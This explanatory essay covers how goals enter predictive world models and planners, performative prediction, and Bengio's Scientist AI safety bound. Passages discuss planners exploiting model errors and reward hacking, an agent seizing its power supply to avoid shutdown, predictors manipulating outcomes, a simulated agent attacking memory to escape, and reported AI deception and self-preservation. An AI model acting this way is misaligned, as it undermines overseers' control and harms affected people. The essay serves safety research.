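- cupboard: 0 + ln 0.01 ≈ −4.61.

The robot goes to the maze. But if the designers swap the probabilities of the maze and the cupboard, the maze scores −4.11 and the cupboard −0.11, so the robot goes to the dark cupboard. If the preferences are equal, only information affects its choice, and the robot explores the maze until it has learned it.

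*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* says that expected free energy solves the dark-room problem elegantly, because people don't expect to spend long periods in dark rooms, though a bat might. It does solve the problem, but much of the solution comes from the preferences, p*. The information term gives the robot a reason to explore while there is something left to learn. After that, its behaviour depends on p* alone.

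### A preference distribution is a reward

Designers can turn any reward r(o) that depends on the observation into a preference distribution:

p*(o) = exp(r(o)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(r(o)) over all observations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm gives

ln p*(o) = r(o) − ln Z.

Since ln Z is the same for every plan of a given length, ranking those plans by expected log preference gives the same order as ranking them by expected reward. Any preference distribution that gives every observation a nonzero probability can also be converted into a reward, ln p*(o).

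For the cup, designers might assign a reward of 2 if it ends up on the table, 0 if it stays where it is and −3 if it breaks. The corresponding preferences are probabilities of about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. A robot that maximises the expected log of these probabilities makes the same choices as one that maximises the expected reward, as long as neither also seeks information.

Active inference moves the specification problem from the reward to the preferences, so any mistake in the reward carries over too. Giving the wheeled robot +1 for each docking and 0 for anything else is equivalent to making a docking e (about 2.7) times as probable in p* as any other observation. The robot can still do well by docking repeatedly.

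The theory puts information and preference in the same units, so designers don't have to add a separate bonus for exploration, but they still have to decide how strong the preferences are. If the reward for one room is 0.1 higher than for another, and the second room offers 0.5 nats more information, the robot chooses the second. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 raises the first room's reward advantage to 1, so the robot chooses the first room instead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, with no information term, the same multiplication wouldn't change which policy is best.

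Critics also disagree about how much the theory explains. *The Problems with Prediction* divides the dark-room problem into three concerns: whether such a general theory has empirical content, whether it can specify the environment an animal's actions should lead to, and whether it accounts for exploration. Expected free energy addresses exploration well, but its equation doesn't specify what the preferred distribution, p*, should be.

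### Exploration shapes the map

An agent's rule for choosing data also affects what its predictive model represents. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated tree-shaped maze with 127 places and water at the end of one branch. The model learned to predict the next place and the chance of a reward there.

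While exploring, the agent favoured moves with high expected information gain,

H[z before the move] − E[H[z after the next observation]],

where z is the model's latent for the coming step and H is its uncertainty. At each exploratory step, the agent switched to a reward-seeking mode with probability p and then headed for wherever the model predicted water. After reaching the water, it had to explore for seven steps. The architecture, the loss and the maze stayed the same, so differences between agents came from p and the paths it produced.

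Agents that explored more learned the maze's connections faster and more accurately. Their latents also formed a more orderly map, which clearly separated movements towards the ends of the branches from movements back to the start. Strongly reward-driven agents visited fewer places and often failed to learn where the water was. Agents with p between about 0.025 and 0.05 reached the water fastest, because they explored enough to find it and then used what they had learned.

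This tests the effect of data more cleanly than the Dreamer ablations do. The prediction loss included the error in predicting reward, but this was true for every agent.

Shilova and colleagues also trained the same model on the paths of real mice in a maze with this layout. The model's latents were more orderly when the paths came from mice that spread their visits more evenly. This is only an association, because the researchers had no control over how much each mouse explored. The latents also come from the model, not from the mice's brains.

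The purely exploratory agents (p = 0) learned the maze's connections very well but took a long time to reach the water. Information gain gave them no reason to return to the water once they knew where it was.

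## How is a goal added to a predictive model, and can it be misspecified too?

The purely exploratory agents in the tree-shaped maze could predict where the water was but had no reason to go back to it. To make a predictive model do something, engineers have to add a goal, and they mostly do this in one of three ways.

| Method | Who supplies the goal | Form of the goal | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
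| Plan towards a goal image | Whoever takes the picture | A picture of the desired result | The picture includes things nobody asked for |
| Add a reward or cost | Designers, or people who rate examples | A formula or a scoring network | Bad behaviour gets a good score |
| Predict a demonstrator's actions | Demonstrators, and whoever selects the recordings | Recorded actions | The recordings include mistakes |

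### Planning towards a picture

A planner uses a world model to try out actions without moving. It encodes the goal image as z_g and looks for the actions that minimise

C(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖,

where ẑ_T is the representation that the model predicts after the last action.

There are too many action sequences to try them all, so many planners use the cross-entropy method (CEM). CEM draws a few hundred random sequences, scores each with the world model, and keeps the best few. It then fits a distribution to those few, draws new sequences from it, and repeats. Suppose each sequence is a single action whose best value is 3, and the first samples, drawn around 0, are −1.2, 0.4, 1 and 2. The best two are 1 and 2, so the next samples centre on 1.5.

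In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of planning on real robot arms. They first trained an encoder on over a million hours of internet video by having it predict the features of hidden regions. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of people steering an arm by remote control. The training used no labels for task, reward or success.

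During the tests, the arm carried out only the first action of each plan before the planner started again from a new camera image. The tests took place in two labs that don't appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. The table gives average success rates. Octo is a robot policy that learned by copying demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned it on the same collection of recordings.

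| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Surprisingly, V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing an object than at just grasping it. With 20 trials per task, this could be chance, but the planner also had more help with the longer task. It received three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and worked towards them for 4, 10 and 4 steps. A person had therefore already divided the task into stages. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

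V-JEPA 2's planner chooses actions to minimize a number rather than maximize a reward. That number can fail to match what people want, just as a reward can.

### What else is in the picture?

Suppose someone photographs the cup on the table in the morning, with a chair beside it. By evening the cup is on the floor and the chair is against the wall. If separate latents encode the cup, the chair and the light, the squared distance from the goal might be

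4 (cup) + 9 (chair) + 25 (light) = 38.

The robot can't change the daylight, so the 25 is the same for every plan and doesn't affect which is best. Moving the chair back lowers the total by 9, while putting the cup on the table lowers it by only 4. If the robot has time for only one, it moves the chair.

In a real encoder, the light may also change the latents that encode the cup. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) changed one visual property at a time in the block-pushing task Push-T. LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 50.8% to 6% when the background changed colour, and to 12% when the agent changed colour. These failures show that the model is sensitive to appearance, but they don't show that the planner chose actions to restore the old colours. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) reports that moving dots, which never affected the agent, lowered planning performance by 75%.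 The drop was 17% with an encoder designed to be less sensitive to the background.

Some changes do much less harm. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), agents had to reach an object in a house. Their average success stayed between 89% and 94% when the lighting, sky, clutter or other objects changed, but new surface materials lowered it more. Changing only the goal object's appearance cut one agent's success from 94% to 58%. That agent had learned end to end with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, so training with a reward doesn't stop a goal from depending on appearance.

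A goal image can be a poor guide even when it contains nothing irrelevant, because a position can look similar to the goal and still be far from it. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) compares the encoded goal image with encoded images of a ball at every legal position. The comparison involves no predictions, so errors in a world model can't affect it. Far from the goal, the distance between encodings sometimes favoured a similar-looking position on the wrong side of a wall. To get through the doorway, the ball may first have to move to places where this distance is larger. A planner that looks further ahead can find that the detour brings the ball closer to the goal, but it has more sequences to search and its prediction errors accumulate.

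A goal image can also be too specific. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated four-legged robot that has to reach a place in a maze. The goal image also shows the robot's legs in a particular pose, which doesn't matter. The team stacked several world models, each predicting further ahead than the one below. The higher levels lost most of the information about leg pose but kept the robot's position, and their plans supplied intermediate goals for the lower levels. The success rate rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three.

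Removing the leg pose from the goal didn't achieve this alone. When the team scored plans in the top level's latents without dividing the route into stages, only 22% succeeded. The higher levels also drop details that change quickly, even if they matter to the task. If the task were to lift a leg, these levels would discard the goal.

### Plans that only work in the model

A plan can fail even if the goal is right, because the planner picks whatever scores best according to the model. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber describe a clear case in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They trained a world model on the video game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs at the player. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts, they then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a tiny policy inside the model.

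There was nothing wrong with the goal, which was to survive, but in some runs the policy found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting. If a fireball began to form, the policy moved in a way that made it disappear. Neither movement works in the real game. Policies usually got a perfect score in one version of the model but did worse than random play in the real game.

A longer search makes the planner more likely to choose a bad plan because the model underestimates its cost. Suppose a good plan has a cost of 1, which the model predicts correctly. Bad plans have a true cost of 10, but the model's predictions for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. Each bad plan then has about a 0.135% chance of looking better than the good one. The chance that at least one does is about 1.3% if the planner tries 10 bad plans, and about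 74% if it tries 1,000.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found this effect in several released world models. In one task, an agent has to get through a door in a wall. CEM's plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The predicted cost was almost useless for telling these failures from successes.

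This happened in only some of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

Their repair uses a small network to estimate the total movement needed to get from one predicted state to the next. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match that estimate. On the wall task, this raised the final success rate from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. Many of the failures on that task were caused by position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82%.

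*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J_T(π) be the expected total reward of policy π in the real world T, and J_M(π) the same quantity according to a model M. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) but J_M(π′) > J_M(π).

For example, the route around the wall might really be worth 5 and the route straight at it 0, while the model values them at 5 and 6. The paper proves that if all policies are allowed, including ones that change over time, a model avoids such reversals only if it ranks every policy exactly as the real world does. (The proof leaves out cases in which every policy has the same value.)

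The paper also proves that every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking in which the model is right and the reward is wrong. The converse doesn't hold. However, the definition treats a tiny reversal the same as a disastrous one, and it doesn't depend on whether a planner would find the reversal. The paper adds a version that tolerates small reversals and calculates how far ahead a planner can safely look under that version.

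### Does a more accurate model give better plans?

Maes and colleagues found that prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed. They ran 256 Push-T trials in each of four settings, from familiar recordings to scenes with new colours, shapes and sizes. The errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even in the least familiar setting. Researchers call this objective mismatch, because training reduces prediction error, whereas the user wants good actions.

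A model's average error doesn't show whether its errors change the decision. Suppose turning left is worth 10 to a robot and turning right is worth 9. A model that predicts 9.4 for left and 9.6 for right is off by only 0.6 each time, but it leads the robot to turn right. A model that predicts 15 for left and 14 for right is off by 5 each time, but it leads the robot to turn left, which is the better choice.

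In the Doom experiment in *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's fireballs move more randomly than the real ones. This made the model less faithful to the game, but policies that did well in it generally did better in the real game too, because the added randomness made the model's flaws harder to exploit.

Some researchers conclude that a model should predict only what affects value. Grimm and colleagues formalised this idea in 2020 as value equivalence. Two models are equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and value functions V, if they always give the same result for

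R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

averaged over the actions that each policy chooses. This is the quantity that planning used earlier to spread value through a learned map.

Suppose a cup on the table is worth 10, and the curtains behind it move half the time. An accurate model predicts moving and still curtains equally often, which gives an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10. A model that always predicts still curtains also gives 10. Its error about the curtains doesn't affect the plan, and the model can use its capacity for the cup. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned chess, Go and Atari games, follows a similar principle by predicting rewards, values and good moves instead of future images.

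The disadvantage is that the designers have to specify what is valuable before the model learns what to represent. If they forget to penalise breaking a wine glass, a broken glass and an intact one have the same value, and the model can treat them as identical. Correcting the reward later won't be enough, because the model can't predict which actions break the glass. A model trained on sensory prediction might also have left out the glass, but its training doesn't depend on the designers specifying what is valuable.

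Maes and colleagues' platform includes TD-MPC2, a model that learns by predicting rewards and values. After training on fixed recordings, it solved 12% of Push-T problems, compared with 94% for LeWorldModel. This isn't a fair test of value equivalence, since the team suspects that TD-MPC2 tried actions unlike those in the recordings and predicted their results wrongly.

### A hand-built cost

Designers cannot provide a goal image for every result they want from a robot that works in a flat for years. They can instead train a policy on rewards that a world model predicts, as Dreamer does, or write a cost function for a planner to minimise.

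In his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun proposes an agent with a predictive world model and a separate module, the intrinsic cost, that supplies its goal. This module computes a single number for "discomfort" from the current or predicted state. Low battery charge or excessive force on a joint would raise the number. New experiences, praise from people or signs of joy in people nearby could lower it. The module is fixed, but a trainable critic estimates future costs.

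LeCun calls this cost intrinsic because the agent computes it internally, but its designers still have to write it. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that nobody knows what to write. For example, an agent that avoids low battery charge and predicts that people might not recharge it has a reason to take control of its own power supply. Removing the battery term from the cost doesn't help much, because staying switched on and having resources are useful for almost any goal, including designing a better solar cell. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

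The social terms have a different problem, which is that a learned network would compute them and its scores could be wrong. Byrnes guesses that designers would pay people to rate video frames for joy, praise and pain, train a network on the ratings, and freeze it inside the agent. That network might give its best score to people strapped into beds on a heroin drip who keep thanking the machine, or a high score to a film of happy people with strange textures added. A planner that searches for high scores would tend to find such errors, much as CEM finds errors in a world model. The critic is also a learned network, so the planner can find errors in it too.

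LeCun's partial answer is that the intrinsic cost must be immutable so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour. This would stop learning from corrupting the cost, but it would also preserve any mistakes already in it.

Byrnes also considers the reply that LeCun's paper is a broad vision that leaves every component vague, and that kind people show that a solution exists. He answers that we don't know how the brain produces kindness, and that anyone creating a new intelligent species should settle whether it will care about people before doing anything else. He admits that his examples depend on a guess about how the module would work, but his more basic point, that the cost is another specification designers can get wrong, doesn't.

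### Prediction and reward in the brain

Byrnes thinks the brain has a similar division of labour. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he suggests that much of the cortex outside the frontal lobes builds a model of the world from prediction errors alone, while reward trains decisions. If someone opens a parcel expecting a book and finds a screwdriver, the error corrects their beliefs about the parcel whether or not they wanted a screwdriver.

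Byrnes says he is oversimplifying, and the anatomical claim is more specific than the behavioural evidence can support. But the division fits Tolman and Honzik's rats, which learned the maze before they got food for running it.

Byrnes writes that proving the predictive part harmless would be "an infinitesimal step" towards showing that the whole system is harmless. He expects the whole system to be dangerously misaligned by default, because reward and planning would determine its actions.

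### Copying a demonstrator

People can show a system what to do instead of writing a cost function. In behaviour cloning, a network trains on recordings to predict the demonstrator's next action, for example by minimising −ln π(aₜ | oₜ), and the robot then carries out the predicted actions. The goal comes from what the demonstrators did and which recordings the designers kept.

The network learns the demonstrators' mistakes as well as their successes. It can also fail when every demonstration is good. For example, if half the demonstrators walk around a wine glass on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average direction, which leads straight into the glass.

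Goals taken from recordings may not match what people wanted either. To fine-tune Octo, Assran and colleagues took random segments of recordings and used an image from up to 20 steps later as the goal. This is a sensible way to teach a robot how to reach a given state, but if a demonstrator drops a cup, it can label the broken cup as the goal. Someone still has to choose which goals are worth reaching.

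Copying and planning can be combined. The model in *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) learns to predict both the next latents and the recorded actions. It learns a distribution over actions, so it can go left or right around the glass without averaging the two. Given a goal image, it samples likely actions and adjusts them to bring the predicted result closer to the goal. Across ten simulated tasks, it succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel with CEM. Starting from familiar actions, with a small penalty for straying far from them, probably also makes planning less likely to exploit the model's errors.

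Frontier language models also combine these methods. Pretraining teaches them to predict text. A model with only this training may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its data. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on example answers, which is a form of behaviour cloning, and train it further with rewards based on human preferences or automatic tests. The models that most people use have had this reward training, so "it only predicts the next word" is an incomplete description of how they were trained.

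## Can a system trained only to predict still steer the world?

Even if developers leave out rewards, goal images and demonstrations, a predictor can affect the world because people act on its forecasts. A bank that predicts a high risk of default will charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt, Mendler-Dünner, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic used this example in a 2020 paper that set out the theory of performative prediction, where predictions change the outcomes they are about. Whether such a predictor steers events towards particular outcomes depends on whether its training takes this influence into account.

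### A forecast that changes its own odds

Suppose a website publishes the probability q that a small town's petrol station will run dry that day. Drivers who see a high number rush to fill up, so the real chance becomes

p = 0.2 + 0.6q.

A forecast of 0 produces a 20% chance of running dry, and a forecast of 1 produces an 80% chance. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 0.5. The expected squared error is

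p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = 0.2 + 0.2q(1 − q),

which is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.20 at q = 0 or q = 1. The one accurate forecast therefore has the highest error of all. Squared error is a proper score, but proper scores only favour honest forecasts if the forecast can't change the event.

One way to train the forecaster is to try different forecasts on the town and keep the one with the lowest error. The forecast eventually settles at 0 or 1. If it settles at 1, the station runs dry on 80% of days, even though forecasts were selected only for low error.

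Another way is to refit the forecaster each month to how often the station ran dry under the previous forecast. The table starts from a forecast of 0.

| Month | Forecast | Resulting chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.232 |
| 3 | 0.320 | 0.392 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.392 | 0.435 | 0.248 |
| Eventually | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Each refit is the best possible fit to last month's data, yet the error goes up every time.

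Gradient descent on recorded outcomes behaves like refitting. At q = 0.3 the station runs dry on 38% of days, so each update moves the forecast up towards 0.38. Trial and error moves it down, because a lower forecast calms the drivers and makes the outcome easier to predict. Both methods use the same loss, but only trial and error takes into account the forecast's effect on the town.

The refitted forecaster has no incentive to steer, but it can still do harm. When the website publishes its forecast of 0.5, the station runs dry on half of all days, compared with a fifth if the website had kept publishing 0.

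### When does refitting settle?

The 2020 paper calls a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected error on the data its own use produces. A model is performatively stable if refitting it to those data leaves it unchanged. In the petrol station example, 0 and 1 are optimal and 0.5 is stable.

The gap can be much smaller. In the paper's example of a biased coin whose odds shift with the forecast, one choice of numbers gives a stable forecast of 62.5%. The forecast with the lowest error is 66.7%, slightly above the true chance of 63.3% that it produces.

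The paper proves that refitting converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere, and if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, reports that refitting can also reach stable points with neural networks. When the conditions fail, refitting may never settle. For example, if a forecast of a traffic jam makes drivers avoid the road, so that p = 1 − q, refitting can alternate between forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Trial and error would settle at 0.5 here, so it isn't always worse than refitting.

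*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case like the petrol station, in which repeatedly refitting the model converges to the highest expected error. It proposes minimising the error on the data that results from the model's own predictions. That makes sense if low error is the only aim, but for the petrol station it would mean publishing a forecast of 0 or 1.

Checking forecasts against outcomes can miss this kind of influence. A forecast of 1 would fail the check, because the station runs dry on only 80% of days. But *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes and whose predicted outcomes are computationally indistinguishable from the real ones.

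### Could a predictor manipulate by mistake?

In 2019 Byrnes hoped to build a safe question-answering system from self-supervised learning alone, but soon found a way it might go wrong. Suppose engineers ask the network to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on journal articles about whichever material it names. The network gives pyrite a 60% probability and hematite 40%. The articles on pyrite are so odd that even the most likely one has only a 10% chance of coming next, while the most likely article on hematite has a 30% chance.

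A consistent predictor adds up the probabilities of all the articles that could follow, so it keeps pyrite at 60%. A network that compares only the most plausible complete story for each mineral gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for pyrite and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for hematite, so it names hematite. Its answer depends partly on what the engineers will do next, which is a mild form of manipulation.

A reader replied that gradient descent wouldn't encourage this, because each update moves the network towards the text that actually appeared. The petrol station example supports the reply, since the refitted forecaster settles at 0.5 even though 0 and 1 have lower errors. Krueger and colleagues' result for ordinary gradient descent also supports it.

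Byrnes had made much the same argument, but he worried about faulty reasoning rather than incentives. Someone who learns that a likely event causes an unlikely one should usually raise their estimate of the unlikely event's probability. People sometimes lower their estimate of the likely event's probability instead, and a network might too.

The gradient-descent reply suggests that training won't systematically strengthen such errors, which makes a persistent plan to manipulate people less likely, but it doesn't rule the errors out. By 2021 Byrnes had moved in this direction. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* calls the problem "just another entry in the long boring list of possible reasoning errors" and predicts that it will fade as a system learns to monitor its own thinking. This is still only an argument, because Byrnes had asked readers to test the idea on real language models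 and the exchange includes no such test.

### Predicting people who have goals

A predictor can also produce goal-directed behaviour because it models people who have goals. A good video predictor will show a toddler continuing to reach for a cup, and a good text predictor will continue a con artist's email with the next lie. Neither predictor is trying to get the cup or the victim's money, but if someone connects its output to a robot arm or an email account, the system carries out the plan of the person it is modelling.

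Experiments provide evidence of this kind of copying. In *Countdown-Code*, several models learned a tendency to cheat from the few examples of cheating in their fine-tuning data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that models trained on text mentioning undesirable behaviour are more likely to reproduce it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also cites a growing number of studies that found deception and self-preservation in AI systems. These studies are weaker evidence about prediction, because it is hard to tell from tests on a finished assistant which behaviors it copied and which its reward training reinforced.

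In 2019, Byrnes proposed a way to control whose behaviour the network would predict. Users would ask how a person would probably find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without advanced AI, rather than asking for the cure itself. Without the condition about AI, a network that predicts advanced AI will exist might predict what an AI with its own goals would write.

Byrnes also considers a network that models a person who believes they live in a simulation and wants to break out of it. A detailed enough model of that person might include the steps of an attack on the computer's memory, and running the model would carry them out. Byrnes thinks the logic is sound, but he is mildly optimistic because a system could learn not to simulate a hostile agent in such detail. He has no experimental evidence for either the danger or the remedy.

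### Could a goal form inside the predictor?

A network might instead develop a goal of its own because the goal, or the planning ability behind it, helped it predict. To analyse this, Byrnes distinguishes calculation steps that occur only because of what they contribute to the prediction from steps that occur because of their expected effects on the world outside the algorithm. Steps of the first kind would occur for the same reasons if the computer ran in a sealed bunker under the sea.

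Search can be harmless. A network might try several interpretations of a blurred image and keep the one that fits best. This makes it an optimiser of a sort, but it optimises only its own guesses. Byrnes expects this kind of search to be hard to avoid in a capable predictor.

Byrnes doubts that gradient descent would push a predictor from this kind of search towards acting in the world, since accounting for its effects wouldn't improve its predictions of recorded data. He calls this a low-confidence hunch and offers a counterexample. Some people who suspect they live in a simulation might try to influence whoever runs it, although all their experience comes from inside it.

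Hubinger's objection about simplicity applies here too, and neither he nor Byrnes measures which networks are simplest.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a more formal attempt to build a predictor without goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is developing it with colleagues at the organisation LawZero and elsewhere. Its Predictor receives a statement, such as that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and outputs a probability. Training aims at the Bayesian posterior

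Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where y is the statement, x is the context, P₀ is a broad prior and Dₙ is a fixed set of n records.

The design is meant to prevent imitation by changing how text enters the data. A pipeline turns most text into records of who claimed what, and writes only measurements, proofs and program outputs as plain facts. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ becomes evidence that the society made a claim, and the truth of that claim becomes a hidden variable that the Predictor has to estimate. The Predictor would then learn about con artists from the con artist's email without being trained to write the next lie. But Bengio and colleagues give only the requirements for this pipeline and no algorithm that meets them.

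Training also has to be consequence-invariant, meaning that the objective, the updates and the choice of which saved model to keep must not depend on what happens when people use the answers. This rules out trial and error on the petrol station's town. It also rules out keeping whichever model has the lowest error after release, or whichever one customers like best, which companies might find hard to give up.

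Outcomes that people observe after release can still enter a later training run as ordinary records. The Predictor treats a published forecast as an intervention, so it can learn the rule 0.2 + 0.6q instead of copying last month's frequency. Byrnes suggests something similar, which is to tell a predictor what people did with its predictions. A separate program, the Scaffold, then looks for a forecast that remains correct once published:

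q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q is the trained Predictor. At the petrol station, this gives 0.5.

### When many forecasts are correct

Sometimes more than one forecast satisfies this condition. In an example from the paper, a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of moving up equals the published forecast when that is between 0.25 and 0.75, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could therefore drive the counter to 100 by forecasting 0.75 whenever it is below 100 and 0.25 whenever it is above, and comparing its forecasts with outcomes would reveal no error.

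The formal definition of consequence-invariance is meant to exclude this. It considers every relabelling σ of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, and requires

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

If the counter starts at 0, swapping "up" and "down" is such a relabelling. It turns a pull towards 100 into a pull towards −100, so a predictor that pulled only towards 100 would break the rule. Bengio and colleagues point out that a pull towards 0 would still be allowed, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. They also require the symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained network will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

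If several forecasts are correct, the Scaffold must choose among them using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. This choice can determine where the counter goes. Somebody still has to specify which outcomes are better, but they do so in readable code rather than leaving it hidden in the Predictor's weights.

### What does the safety bound say?

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail, to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a harm the designers have defined, compared with staying silent. The Scaffold withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, despite this guardrail, its released answers would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set amount over the whole period of use.

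The main theorem states that, at any point in training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous networks among untrained, randomly initialised networks with about the same loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction at any level of loss. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, so it rules nothing out.

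The proof only adds up the probabilities over all levels of loss, so its conclusion depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are, but say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They think C is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous networks.

The argument for a small R depends on the sparsity assumption that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of networks made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

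Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The point about independence matters because one flaw in a network can cause thousands of related errors. If one network in a million had learned to underestimate every slow-acting psychological harm, R could be about one in a million. Hubinger's point about simplicity is also relevant here, because a single goal would be a compact way to coordinate many errors.

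The paper replies that coordinated errors are rare at any given loss, whether they come from a hidden goal or an ordinary mistake. That may be true, but it mostly restates the assumption. Researchers could refute a proposed value of R by finding many dangerous networks at the same loss, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

### What the bound leaves out

Bengio and colleagues list many limits of the bound, which doesn't cover misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures danger by the ideal posterior Pₙ, so it can't show that the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard. They also have to assume that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor matched Pₙ exactly. Someone must also define the harm, and Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem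 by itself.

Another objection is that a network's answers may not reveal everything its internal calculations represent. The design partly addresses this with an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate, so that people can inspect the reasoning. The paper acknowledges that some internal knowledge might never appear in words. LawZero's shorter account concludes more confidently that the training "does not produce a schemer", but the theorem supports only a conditional claim about probabilities.

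Very little of this transfers directly to a robot that predicts camera images. Its designers can hold the recordings fixed and ban selection by consequences, but the guardrail needs a Predictor that can estimate the probability of a harm described in words. A network that outputs pixels or latents can't do that without another component to connect them to language, and errors in that component could cause the guardrail to miss a hazard.

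### Why Byrnes moved on

Byrnes lost enthusiasm for his 2019 proposal mainly because he stopped believing that prediction alone would make a system capable enough. He had also wanted an iron-clad guarantee against manipulation. The solar-cell problem undermined that guarantee, but he later considered the problem much less important.

Byrnes thinks a predictor can answer questions that need no deliberation. For harder questions, a system has to break the problem into parts, try different approaches and abandon dead ends. Byrnes compares this to learning to win a video game, because it often becomes clear only at the end whether the early moves were good. He concludes that such a system needs reinforcement learning to discover which strategies work. He remains slightly optimistic that careful developers could keep the predictive part of the system from manipulating anyone.

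Bengio and colleagues would put any agency that creative thought requires into the Scaffold, which can call on a separate agent and use the Predictor to check the agent's proposals. But their bound covers only the Predictor and doesn't establish that agents built around it are safe. If Byrnes is right about hard problems, the bound wouldn't cover the systems best able to solve them.
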